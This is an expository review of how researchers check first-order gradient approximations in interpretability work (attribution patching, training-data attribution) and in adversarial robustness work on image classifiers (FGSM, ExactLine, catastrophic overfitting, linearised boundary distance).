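# Checking simplifying assumptions and approximations in interpretability and robustness research

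## What an approximation is and what it means to check one

Interpretability research studies why a neural network produces its outputs, and robustness research studies how far an input can change before the output changes too. Both fields rest on measurements that take a lot of computation to make in full, so researchers often substitute an approximation, which is an estimate that takes less computation. Most of these estimates come from derivatives. They are accurate only where an assumption about the network holds, usually that its response is proportional to the size of a change. Researchers can often test this assumption by making the full measurement on a small sample and comparing it with the estimate.

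### The first-order estimate and its remainder

A neural network is a function from inputs to scores. An image classifier takes a list of pixel values x and returns one score per class, and the class with the highest score is its prediction. A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns one score for each possible next token. Both compute their scores through layers of intermediate numbers called activations.

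Pick one score and write f(x) for it. The gradient ∇f(x) lists its partial derivatives, one for each number in the input. Each is the rate at which f changes when that number alone changes. Backpropagation, the algorithm behind the training of networks, computes all of them in one backward pass, which costs about as much as a few ordinary evaluations of f (forward passes), however many inputs there are. Suppose now that the input moves by a step d. The first-order Taylor estimate of the new score is

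f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·d

where the dot product multiplies each derivative by the change in its own input and adds up the results. The part that the estimate misses is the remainder, R(d). If f has continuous second derivatives, Taylor's theorem gives an exact expression for it:

R(d) = ½ dᵀH(z)d, for some point z on the line between x and x + d

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes from place to place. If M is the greatest curvature anywhere on the line from x to x + d, the remainder is at most ½M‖d‖² in size. Halving the step cuts this bound to a quarter but only halves the first-order term, so the estimate becomes very good for small enough steps, unless the gradient has no component along d. The bound depends on the curvature along the whole path because a network can have almost no curvature at x, where the gradient is taken,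 and still bend sharply halfway to x + d.

The same formula works inside the network. When x is an activation and f is everything downstream of it, the gradient estimates how the score would change if that activation took another value.

### Networks that are linear in pieces

Many networks use a nonlinearity called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. For these networks the picture of smooth curvature is wrong. Once it is settled which neurons are on and which are off, nothing nonlinear remains. With one hidden layer, for instance,

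f(x) = w·D(Wx + b) + c

where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one. Further layers add more factors of the same kind. All inputs with the same on-off pattern therefore share one affine map (a linear map plus a constant), and the network cuts its input space into flat-sided regions, or polytopes, with one such map for each, as *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) explains. Inside a region the first-order estimate is exact. The error arrives when the step crosses a face into the next region, where the gradient jumps.

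The function f(x) = max(0, x) has gradient 0 at x = −1, so the estimated effect of a step of 3 is 0, but the true change is 2. The second derivative at x = −1 is also 0, so checking it would not reveal the error.

How often a step crosses a face depends on how finely the network divides the space. A network with n neurons can have at most 2ⁿ regions, a bound that *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) calls trivial, and real networks have far fewer. The same paper cites a result by Hanin and Rolnick that the average number of regions along a straight line grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, though that is still many faces for a large network. According to *Locally Linear Attributes*, the total number of regions in trained networks typically grows as a polynomial whose degree is the input dimension, which is commonly more than 1,000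 for images.

Transformers mostly use smooth nonlinearities. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that the usual ones (GELU, SiLU and softmax) are smooth enough for the Taylor expansion to apply with a bounded remainder. So a transformer's curvature is spread along the path instead of concentrated at kinks, as it is in a ReLU network.

### What the estimates replace

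In most of this literature, an explanation is an attribution, which gives each possible cause of an output a number for how much it contributed. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible causes into features of the input, examples in the training data and components inside the model. The obvious way to test any one of them is to change it and see what happens to the output, but the number of candidates makes it hard to test them all.

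For input features, the experiment takes at least one run of the model per feature. For internal components, the experiment is called activation patching. Researchers run the model on one prompt, replace a single activation with its value on a contrasting prompt, and record the change in the output. Each replacement needs its own forward pass. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching, the gradient-based substitute, estimates all of these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass.

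The effect of training data is harder to measure, because the experiment requires removing an example and training the model again. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs in its validation experiment to measure the effect of removing 50 examples, one at a time, from the training data of GPT2-small, a small language model. For each of 50 random seeds, it trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one example. Protocols that use less compute still need hundreds of retrainings, and *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for methods that trace outputs to training data, describes scaling them much beyond small language models as infeasible.

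A robustness measurement asks a different thing of the network and runs into the same wall. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, define the robustness of a classifier F at an input x as

ρ(x) = inf{‖e‖ : F(x + e) ≠ F(x)}

In words, it is the length of the shortest change e that alters the predicted class, or the distance from x to the nearest decision boundary. The definition covers every direction in input space, which has 150,528 dimensions for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Etmann and colleagues note that the distance can be infeasible to compute, and it has to be computed separately for each input. Here too, we can use a gradient to approximate the distance, by treating the scores as linear and solving for the point where two of them are equal.

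The reference value is the more direct measurement that a researcher checks an estimate against, such as the result of actually running the patching, attacking the classifier, or retraining the model. The approximation error is the reference value minus the estimate. Zhang and Wang use the same sign convention.

### A decisive component that looks minor

The logistic function s(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It is steep around a = 0 and flat at both ends. Suppose a component feeds its activation a into this function, and patching changes a from 4 on the original prompt to −4. The output falls from 0.982 to 0.018, a change of −0.964, so the component determines nearly the whole output. But the slope at a = 4 is s(4)(1 − s(4)) = 0.0177, and multiplying it by the step of −8 gives an estimated change of −0.141. The approximation error is −0.823.

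Shorter steps from the same starting point do better:

| Step from a = 4 | First-order estimate | True change | Error as a share of the true change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.0018 | −0.0019 | 5% |
| −1 | −0.018 | −0.029 | 40% |
| −2 | −0.035 | −0.101 | 65% |
| −8 | −0.141 | −0.964 | 85% |

The gradient is correct and identical in every row. Adding the curvature at a = 4 to the estimate recovers only part of the shortfall at the full step. The general bound on the remainder doesn't help much either. The logistic function's maximum curvature is about 0.096, so for a step of 8 the bound allows an error of up to 3.1, while the function's entire range is 1.

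An error of this kind can also reverse a ranking. Patching might move a second component, with the same function downstream, from 0.5 to −0.5. The function is nearly linear over that range, so the estimate of −0.235 is close to the true change of −0.245. A researcher who ranks the two components by their estimates will rank the second one higher, although the first has about four times its effect. If the researcher then runs the real intervention only on the leading candidates, a common way to save computation, they may never test the first component.

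This happens in real models. An attention head in a transformer computes a weight for each earlier token by comparing a query vector with that token's key vector and applying a softmax to the results. Kramár and colleagues observe that when only one key varies, the softmax reduces to exactly the logistic function above. If a head attends strongly to a token on one prompt and barely at all on the other, the two prompts fall on opposite flat parts of the curve. When they compared estimated with true effects in Pythia-12B, an open language model, they found many components, especially keys and queries, that the estimates ranked far too low.

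### Three questions about an estimate

"Validated" may mean any of three things when applied to a gradient-based estimate, and evidence for one may not establish the others.

1. Does the code compute the estimate correctly?
2. Does the estimate match the reference value at the step size the study uses?
3. Does the reference value measure what the claim is about?

Code needs checking because a wrong gradient rarely causes a crash. In *From Inverse Problems to Adjoint Gradients*, a tutorial on fitting physical simulations to data, Kia (2026) explains that a gradient with a sign error in one block, or with a missing term, often still points downhill. The optimiser keeps improving, but more slowly, and the user assumes the problem is hard. Such errors are arguably even harder to notice in interpretability, because an attribution map has no loss curve that could stall and reveal the mistake.

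The standard remedy is a finite-difference test. Choose a direction u, move a tiny distance ε both ways along it, and compare the measured slope

(f(x + εu) − f(x − εu)) / 2ε

with the computed one, ∇f(x)·u. In Kia's account a good test repeats this over many values of ε. The error of the difference formula shrinks with ε², while the rounding error of the computer grows as 1/ε, so for a correct gradient the mismatch, drawn on logarithmic axes, traces a V with its lowest point near ε = 10⁻⁵ in double precision. For a wrong gradient the curve flattens out and never descends. A related version looks at the Taylor remainder itself, which falls with the square of ε if the gradient is right and only in proportion to ε if it is wrong. One random direction exercises all the derivatives at once, and Kia advises trying two or three.

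PyTorch, a widely used library for building networks, includes such a test, called gradcheck. It computes the Jacobian (the matrix of all first derivatives of all outputs) once by backpropagation and once by central differences, then compares the two entry by entry (PyTorch, *Gradcheck mechanics*, 2026). The default step is 10⁻⁶ (PyTorch, *torch.autograd.gradcheck*), which would be lost to rounding in the 16-bit arithmetic that large language models often use. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) tested step sizes on GPT2-Large and found a workable range, with too much rounding error below it and too much error from curvature above it. The paper recommends locating that range on the exact model in question. Its check measured error as the angle between the two vectors of derivatives, so it would have missed a gradient that was wrong by a constant factor.

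In the logistic example, gradcheck correctly passes at a = 4, where backpropagation and a central difference with a step of 10⁻⁶ both give 0.0177. But the patch is eight million times longer than the test step, and over that distance the estimate misses 85% of the effect. A finite-difference test confirms that the code returns the slope at a point, but it doesn't test whether that slope still describes the function at the end of the patch. Checking that requires running the intervention itself on at least a sample of components.

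The small-step test is still worth running because it helps a researcher find out why an estimate disagrees with activation patching. If the relative error shrinks toward zero as the patch gets shorter, as it does in the table above, the gradient is right and the network is too curved for the full step. If the relative error stays about the same, the likely cause is a bug. A flipped sign, for instance, leaves a relative error of about 2 at every small step.

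Neither comparison addresses what the reference value measures. Activation patching measures the effect of one replacement, taken from one contrasting prompt, on one chosen score, while every other component runs as usual. Claims in interpretability papers tend to be broader, for example that a certain group of attention heads forms the circuit that carries out a task. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) considerably reduce the error of attribution patching, but they warn that accurate effects for single components do not imply that a circuit is faithful when all its parts are intervened on together. Reference values can also be noisy. Retraining without one example gives a different answer each time because training is random, so an estimate that closely matches a single retraining run may have reproduced mostly noise. *Better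 Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) therefore treats the average over many training runs as the quantity to estimate.

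## How far a network stays linear around an input

A first-order estimate is accurate for a short enough step, but robustness researchers study steps large enough to change a classifier's decision. These steps are usually hard to see in images, where a common rule limits the change in each colour value to 4/255 or 8/255 of its full range. Some researchers have concluded that networks are clearly nonlinear over such distances, and others that they are almost linear. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things on different networks.

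### The linear explanation of adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a classifier answer wrongly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed that such inputs exist because networks are too linear. Take a linear score w·x over n pixel values and let each value change by at most ε. The largest possible increase comes from moving every value by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign:

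w·(ε sign(w)) = ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

The sum grows with n, although no single value moves by more than ε. Random signs would move the score much less because most of their contributions cancel. If all the weights have the same size, the chosen signs move the score about √n times as far as random ones typically do, or about 388 times as far for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

To attack a network, Goodfellow and colleagues put the gradient in place of the weights. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) adds

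η = ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

to the image, where J is the training loss, θ the network's parameters and y the correct label. A maxout network, which is piecewise linear, misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The authors took the success of such a cheap linear method as evidence for their explanation.

However, the attack's success rate is only indirect evidence of linearity. The attack works whenever the loss is high enough at the end of the step, which can happen even if the loss curves strongly along the way. The first-order estimate accurately predicts the size of the change only if the slope stays roughly constant along the path or its variations cancel out.

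### Cutting the path into exact pieces

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the assumption with an algorithm called ExactLine. It takes a piecewise linear network and a straight segment between two inputs, Q and R, and returns all the points where the network switches from one affine map to another. It works through the network layer by layer:

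1. An affine layer turns a straight segment into another straight segment, so it adds no breakpoints.
2. At a ReLU layer, the input to neuron i runs in a straight line from Qᵢ to Rᵢ. It reaches zero at the fraction t = −Qᵢ/(Rᵢ − Qᵢ) of the way along. Every such t between 0 and 1 is a breakpoint.
3. For the next layer, the algorithm treats each piece as a separate segment and repeats the procedure. Affine maps preserve ratios along a line, so it can translate each new breakpoint back to a position on the original segment.

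In Sotoudeh and Thakur's small example, a network with two ReLU neurons scores a loan applicant by age and income. On the line segment from a 20-year-old earning $30,000 to a 30-year-old earning $50,000, the first neuron's input rises from −1 to 2 and crosses zero a third of the way along. The second neuron's input falls from 4 to −2 and crosses zero at two thirds. The network therefore has three linear pieces on this segment.

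In a ReLU network with l layers of d neurons each, the number of linear pieces along a segment can grow in proportion to dˡ. In practice, most neurons never switch on or off along a given segment, and Sotoudeh and Thakur's implementation often finished within seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. It took over an hour on large ImageNet networks.

The test used networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs). It followed straight segments from images to their FGSM counterparts, which the network classified differently. These segments contained many breakpoints, so a single affine map did not cover both ends. The test also compared each FGSM segment with one that changed the image by the same amount in a random direction. In one set of results for normally trained networks, the FGSM segments had a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit length as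 the random ones, and the middle half of the ratios lay between 0.99 and 1.76.

Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that adversarial directions are unusually nonlinear, though the excess was modest and absent for about a quarter of the images. They also recognised that the linear explanation of adversarial examples doesn't require the path to stay within one linear piece, since a nearly constant gradient across many pieces would be enough. So they compared the gradient at the image with the gradient in every piece along the path, weighting each piece by its length, and found an average error of more than 250%.

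That is a large number. If the error is relative to the length of the starting gradient, then a gradient that completely reversed direction without changing length would score 200%, so many of these gradients must also have grown. An average can, however, depend heavily on a few images whose starting gradient is close to zero. It also includes changes that have no bearing on the estimate, as the exact formula for the approximation error makes clear:

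f(x + d) − f(x) − ∇f(x)·d = ∫₀¹ (∇f(x + td) − ∇f(x))·d dt

Only the part of the gradient's change that points along the step d contributes to the error in the linear estimate. Change at right angles to d adds to the 250% without affecting that error. The result is good evidence that the gradient isn't constant, but it doesn't measure the error in the predicted change in output.

### Gradients at medium range

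Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) argue in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* that networks are almost linear at the mesoscopic scale, the typical distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. Following earlier theoretical work by Bubeck and colleagues, they place this scale between the microscopic, where no ReLU switches and the network is exactly linear, and the macroscopic, where the network is highly nonlinear.

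They measured this on two image classifiers, one for ImageNet and one for CIFAR100, a relative of CIFAR10 with 100 classes. From each test image they took a step v, divided it into 100 equal parts, and computed the gradient at every stop vᵢ. They then calculated two ratios:

α = ‖∇N(x₀) − ∇N(x₀ + vᵢ)‖ / ‖∇N(x₀)‖

α_part = ‖∇N(x₀ + vᵢ₊₁) − ∇N(x₀ + vᵢ)‖ / ‖∇N(x₀)‖

α is the total change in the gradient since the start of the step, and α_part is the change over one small part of the step. Melamed and colleagues report that both were very small in random directions and varied little between images. In the direction of the gradient, α_part was still very small, but α was larger because the small changes accumulated. α also varied a lot between images in that direction.

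The two steps also differed in length. The random step moved every pixel value by ε. For the gradient step, Melamed and colleagues scaled the raw gradient until its largest entry equalled ε, so most values moved by less. The gradient direction had the larger α even though its step was shorter. An FGSM attack would take a longer step than this one because it moves every value by ε.

In a second experiment, they plotted the class scores along the path to an adversarial example and found that the scores closely followed the straight lines predicted by a first-order estimate. The scores looked less linear for an image that AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, had failed to break. They suggest that such hard cases cause the high variance in α. If so, the network is least linear around the images where robustness estimates are most needed.

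Melamed and colleagues' formal definition requires α to shrink towards zero as the input dimension grows. The average α was nearly the same for the CIFAR100 and ImageNet classifiers, although an ImageNet input has 49 times as many dimensions. They count this in favour of their hypothesis, but a constant α does not meet the definition, and the two cases also differed in network, data and ε. They prove a version of the claim for two-layer networks whose training data lie in a low-dimensional subspace. In directions orthogonal to that subspace, the weights keep their random initial values throughout training, and their contributions average out into a nearly constant gradient. The proof assumes a smooth activation whose slope never gets close to zero, which rules out ReLU.

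The practical evidence for the linear approximation is better. The paper's attack uses a linear formula, computed once at the original image, to choose which wrong classes to target. On every robust ImageNet model tested, it fooled the model on slightly more images than AutoAttack did and ran about five times faster. This supports using the formula to rank candidate classes, since the ranking can be right even when the estimated distances are wrong.

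### How many pieces can make an almost straight line

A path can cross many pieces while its slope barely changes. Let the path run from t = 0 to t = 1, with breakpoints at t₁, t₂ and so on, and let Δₖ be the jump in slope at tₖ. The approximation error at the end of the path is then

Δ₁(1 − t₁) + Δ₂(1 − t₂) + …

The error in a linear estimate depends on the size and sign of the slope changes at the breakpoints, not on the number of breakpoints alone. Suppose 1,000 evenly spaced breakpoints each change the slope by 0.01% of its starting value. If all the changes have the same sign, the slope changes by 10% in total and the estimate is off by about 5%. If the signs are random, the typical error is about 0.2%. But a single breakpoint halfway along that reverses the slope brings the output back to its starting value, so the estimate predicts a change where there is none.

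The first case matches what Melamed and colleagues saw along the gradient, where changes too small to notice between neighbouring stops added up over the whole path. It also explains why ExactLine's piece counts don't contradict their result. The 250% gradient error is harder to reconcile with their result, but the networks were different. Melamed and colleagues tested only robust models, and Sotoudeh and Thakur had found that training for robustness left up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same change of input. So the mesoscopic measurements may not apply to a network that wasn't trained for robustness.

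### What the usual measures miss

| Measure | How to compute it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of the exact linear region | For each ReLU neuron, divide the size of its input by the length of that input's gradient, and take the smallest result | Everything past the first breakpoint, where the gradient may hardly change |
| Pieces per unit length | ExactLine | The size of the jumps in slope |
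| Change of gradient along a path (α) | Compare gradients at sampled points with the gradient at the start | Narrow features between the samples, and whether the change points along the path |
| Local linearity error | Compare the loss at a mixture of two random perturbations with the same mixture of their two losses | Rare directions, including adversarial ones, and the difference between a linear loss and a flat one |
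| Normalised curvature | Divide the norm of the Hessian by the length of the gradient | Bends farther away from the input |

Only ExactLine finds every change in a network's behavior along a path. Sotoudeh and Thakur applied it to ACAS Xu, a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. Inside a region of "weak left" advice, they found a stretch of "strong left" that evenly spaced samples had missed. But ExactLine covers only one line at a time, and it doesn't work on networks with smooth nonlinearities, which have no exact linear pieces. Most transformers have smooth nonlinearities, so they need one of the last three measures.

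A small α also guarantees less in a random direction than along the gradient. If d points along the gradient, the relative error of the estimate can't exceed the largest α on the path. A random d is nearly at right angles to the gradient, so the predicted change is about √n times smaller than for an equal step along the gradient. With an α of 0.1, the error could then in principle be many times larger than the prediction.

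### Robust models on ImageNet

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) compares three versions of a Swin Transformer, an image classifier with smooth nonlinearities. The first had ordinary training. The second had adversarial training, in which each update attacks the training images and then trains the network to classify the attacked versions correctly. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small gradient steps and brings the image back within the limit ε after each one. The third was trained only on unattacked images, with a penalty on large gradients of the loss.

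For each model they computed the local linearity error, a measure from Rocamora and colleagues:

E |aL(x + η₁) + (1 − a)L(x + η₂) − L(x + aη₁ + (1 − a)η₂)|²

L is the loss, a is a random number between 0 and 1, and η₁ and η₂ are random perturbations of up to 4/255 per pixel value. The expression is zero for a linear function. The averages over 10,000 validation images, with accuracy under AutoAttack alongside, were:

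| Training | Accuracy under attack | Local linearity error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 3.55 × 10⁻³ |
| Gradient penalty | 51.58% | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Adversarial (PGD, three steps) | 56.16% | 8.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

Both robust models have errors about two orders of magnitude lower. A few extreme images don't explain the gap, because the average log errors differ by about as much.

But part of the gap could arise just because the robust models' losses are flatter. Dividing a loss by k doesn't change its shape, but it divides this squared error by k². The average length of the loss gradient was 28.7 for the ordinary model and 0.31 for each robust one, a ratio of 93. Dividing the ordinary model's loss by 93 would reduce its error by a factor of about 8,600, more than the whole observed difference. This calculation is rough because the ordinary model's gradients vary enormously between images, but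 it means the local linearity error alone can't show that the robust models are more linear relative to their slope.

Normalised curvature is a better measure of linearity, because rescaling the loss does not change it. It averaged around 10⁴ in the ordinary model, again with very wide variation, and about 2.2 in the robust ones. Robust training therefore seems to make a network's gradients smaller and the network more linear. This fits the linear explanation well enough, since a linear function with a small gradient is hard to attack.

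The two robust models had almost identical curvature at the original images, 2.15 with the gradient penalty and 2.17 with adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues then measured both models along the direction of an attack, starting from 1,000 images. The gradient grew considerably in both, but a short way along the path the curvature of the gradient-penalty model rose well above that of the adversarially trained model, a difference that could not be seen at the original images.

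### When the evidence is a picture

*A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Pal and Vidal, 2020) assumes local linearity to prove a theorem about a game between an attacker and a defender. Each player adds a perturbation of Euclidean length at most ε to the input, and a linearised copy of the classifier determines the winner. The theorem is that the fast gradient method (FGM, the version of FGSM for a Euclidean limit) and a particular smoothing defence are best responses to each other.

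To support the premise, Pal and Vidal cite earlier papers and reproduce a set of plots from one of them. Each plot shows the predicted class on a flat slice around a CIFAR10 image, with the attack direction on one axis and a random direction on the other. The boundaries look roughly straight, but a slice shows only two of 3,072 dimensions, and a straight boundary within it doesn't establish that the gradient at the image correctly predicts where the boundary lies. Pal and Vidal also argue that the premise fails only near places where flat parts of the boundary meet, and that such places have measure zero. The meeting places do have measure zero, but the premise also excludes every point within 2ε of them, and that region has positive volume.

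Their appendix contains a numerical check, although they don't present it as one. For a network that separates the digits 0 and 1, they report accuracy on the real network and on its linearised copy:

| Attack | Defence | Real network | Linearised copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGM | none | 63.0% | 48.3% |
| PGD | none | 47.7% | 85.6% |
| FGM | smoothing | 95.6% | 94.5% |
| PGD | smoothing | 75.1% | 99.1% |

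If the premise held, the last two columns would agree. They are close only for FGM with the smoothing defence. PGD beats FGM on the real network but does worse on the linearised copy, so the approximation reverses their ranking. Pal and Vidal explain that PGD does badly when scored on the linearised copy because it follows the real network's gradients. That is correct, but following those gradients would make no difference if the two networks agreed within the allowed range. Although the theorem is still valid for the linearised game, FGM is not the best attack on this real network, with or without the defence.

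### Training that destroys the linearity it relies on

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute because every attack step needs a forward and a backward pass. An update takes eight passes with three-step PGD and four with FGSM. Using FGSM is sound if the loss is linear within the allowed range, because it then finds the worst perturbation exactly. But training can also lower the loss at the points FGSM reaches by making the function nonlinear between those points and the original image.

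Suppose the loss changes by 3δ − 4δ² when the input moves by δ, with δ limited to the range from −1 to 1. The slope at zero is 3, so FGSM moves to δ = 1. The linear estimate predicts that the loss will rise by 3 there, but it falls by 1. An attack that takes steps of 0.25 soon finds a point where the loss is 0.5 higher, and training on the FGSM point alone would not correct this weakness.

Researchers call the resulting failure catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) describes accuracy under multi-step attacks dropping to 0% within a few epochs (passes through the training data) while accuracy under FGSM rises rapidly. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues reproduced the effect in a Swin Transformer. Around epoch 43, the FGSM-trained model was almost as robust as the other two. At epoch 57, it classified 52% of images correctly under FGSM but only 9.78% under 100-step PGD. This is a form of gradient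 masking, and anyone who evaluated the model only with FGSM would have missed it.

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), Andriushchenko and Flammarion tied the collapse to a measure called gradient alignment:

E[cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η))], with η drawn at random within the limit ε

A cosine near 1 means that the gradient points in nearly the same direction at an image and at a random point nearby. The cosine ignores changes in the gradient's length, but these matter little here because FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that starting FGSM from a random point, a popular remedy, doesn't reliably prevent catastrophic overfitting. Their own remedy, GradAlign, adds a term to the training loss that penalizes poor alignment. It prevented catastrophic overfitting and narrowed the gap to multi-step training, but it slowed training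 because it has to differentiate through a gradient.

Later work suggests the penalty may be unnecessary. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, aligned the class scores instead of the gradients, which halved the training time and gave better results than GradAlign. They then removed the alignment term and found that adding noise to the images was enough. *SORA* lists many other remedies, including larger random noise and attack steps that adapt to each image, so there is still no accepted fix.

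For an FGSM step, the first-order estimate of the change in loss is ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, so it always predicts a rise. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the loss falls instead on some training images, and that a few such cases appear before the collapse. Counting them gives an early warning and needs no extra passes, because FGSM training already computes the loss before and after the step. The count catches only errors of sign, though, so it can miss cases where the loss rises along the path and then falls partway back. A multi-step attack on a few hundred held-out images after each epoch would catch those cases too. This check has to be repeated throughout training, since the Swin Transformer would have passed it at epoch 42.

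## Estimating the distance to the decision boundary

Many studies need the distance from an image to the nearest decision boundary, but a multi-step attack shows only whether it can change the classifier's decision within a fixed limit. Finding the distance exactly is NP-hard for piecewise linear networks, as Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) note in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, and no known exact method is fast on every large network. Researchers instead estimate the distance from gradients, search for close adversarial examples, or try to prove that there are none within some radius.

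### Dividing the score gap by the gradient

Let f_c be the score of the predicted class c, f_j the score of another class, and g_j = f_c − f_j the gap between them. The gap is positive at the image x, and class j overtakes c where it falls to zero. If the scores are linear, a step e changes the gap by ∇g_j(x)·e. The gap falls fastest when e points directly against the gradient, and it then loses ‖∇g_j(x)‖ per unit of distance. So it reaches zero after a distance of g_j(x)/‖∇g_j(x)‖. The nearest boundary belongs to the class with the smallest result:

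ρ̃(x) = min over j ≠ c of (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖∇f_c(x) − ∇f_j(x)‖

Etmann and colleagues call this the linearised robustness. Computing it requires one gradient per class, or 1,000 for an ImageNet classifier. They prove that it equals the true distance if all the scores are affine in a ball around x that is large enough to reach the boundary, but they say that real networks typically violate this condition.

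The estimate divides the gap by its slope at the image, while the true distance is the gap divided by its average slope between the image and the boundary. The estimate can therefore be too large or too small. If the input is a single number, with the boundary at 0 and the image at x = 1, the true distance is 1. When the gap is tanh(3x), its value at the image is 0.995 and its slope is 0.0296, so the estimate is 33.6. When the gap is x³, its value is 1 and its slope is 3, so the estimate is 1/3.

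Both functions have the same sign as x, so they define the same classifier. A gap of 6x also defines that classifier, and for 6x the estimate is exact. The linearised distance therefore depends on the scale of the scores, even when every prediction stays the same. This matters in practice because a softmax turns two scores with a gap of 6x into two probabilities with a gap of tanh(3x). A researcher who uses the scores before the softmax, called logits, gets the correct distance of 1, while one who uses the probabilities gets 33.6.

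With more than one input dimension, the direction can be wrong as well. Wang and colleagues explain that the gradient at an image is perpendicular to the nearest piece of boundary if that piece lies in the image's own linear region. Otherwise, the gradient may be perpendicular to the straight extension of some other piece, in a place where there is no boundary. They compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at the closest adversarial example they could find. On ImageNet, the Euclidean distance between the two gradients was 8.48 for an ordinary network and 0.41 for one trained to resist Euclidean perturbations of length 3. But robust networks usually have shorter gradients, so part of that reduction may come from gradient length rather than direction.

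### A comparison with attack distances

Etmann and colleagues checked the linearised distance against adversarial attacks. They trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on ImageNet with seven different strengths of a penalty on the gradient of the loss. Varying the penalty made some networks more robust than others. For each network, they attacked 1,000 validation images in three ways. The simplest searched along the gradient of the loss, the second was an iterative gradient attack, and the third was the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses optimisation to look for the closest adversarial example.

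They then plotted the linearised distance against the Carlini-Wagner distance for 1,000 images, on one network from each dataset, and found a high correlation in both plots. They concluded that the linearised distance is an adequate approximation, even for the highly nonlinear ImageNet networks.

This is good evidence that the estimate can rank images by robustness, but a high correlation doesn't show that the estimated distances are accurate. If the estimate were three times the true distance on every image, the correlation would still be perfect. Some of the correlation could also come from the score gap alone, because images classified with a wide margin probably tend to be far from the boundary by any measure. Comparing the estimate with the score gap alone would show how much the gradient adds.

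The Carlini-Wagner distance used as the reference value is an upper bound on the true distance, because the attack may not find the nearest adversarial example. An estimate that agrees with it may therefore be too large by the same amount. The attack and linearised distances both rely on gradients, so they are more likely to fail on the same images.

The choice of networks probably helped too. All of them were trained with a gradient penalty, which Etmann and colleagues suspect made their ImageNet networks more linear. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found much lower curvature in a Swin Transformer trained with such a penalty than in an ordinary one. The linearised distance may be considerably less accurate on a network with ordinary training.

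The same experiment could have measured calibration from the distances it computed, by dividing each image's linearised distance by its attack distance and reporting the median and spread of the ratios. If a ratio is above 1, the linearised distance is definitely an overestimate, because the attack found an adversarial example closer to the image. A ratio below 1 is harder to interpret, because the attack may have missed a closer example.

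### From distance to saliency maps

Etmann and colleagues estimated these distances to explain an observation about saliency maps, which show the gradient of a class score with respect to each pixel. People can often recognise the object in a robust network's saliency map, while an ordinary network's map looks more like noise.

Their explanation starts from a linear classifier with two classes, which decides by the sign of x·z. The distance from x to the boundary is |x·z|/‖z‖. Since z is also the gradient of the score, the same expression measures how well the image lines up with its saliency map. They define this alignment for any network as

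α(x) = |x·∇f_c(x)| / ‖∇f_c(x)‖

For a linear classifier, the distance to the decision boundary equals the alignment between an image and its saliency map, so a more robust classifier must have saliency maps that look more like the images.

On ImageNet, a network's median alignment rose with its median distance from the boundary, whichever attack or estimate supplied the distances. On MNIST, it rose and then levelled off. Across individual images within one network, however, alignment correlated strongly with linearised distance on MNIST but showed no visible correlation with it on ImageNet in any of the networks.

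In the ImageNet networks, the product of the image with the scaled gradient was positive about as often as negative, so the median alignment measures how widely these products spread around zero. This spread can increase from one network to the next, along with the median distance to the boundary, even if alignment doesn't predict which images are far from the boundary. A clear saliency map is therefore no evidence that the network classifies that particular image robustly.

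To find out why the link fails, Etmann and colleagues split each score into two parts. If a ReLU network has no biases (the constants that its layers add), doubling the input doubles the scores, and each score equals x·∇f_i(x). Biases add a second part:

f_i(x) = x·∇f_i(x) + β_i(x)

Here β_i(x) is the sum of all the biases, each multiplied by the derivative of the score with respect to it. Now take the two classes that determine the linearised distance. Write G for the gradient of the gap between them and B for the difference between their bias parts. The linearised distance is then

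ρ̃(x) = |x·G + B| / ‖G‖ ≤ |x·G| / ‖G‖ + |B| / ‖G‖

The first term on the right is the alignment of the image with G, and the second comes from the biases. Another source of disagreement is that a saliency map shows the gradient of the predicted class alone, which can point in a different direction from G.

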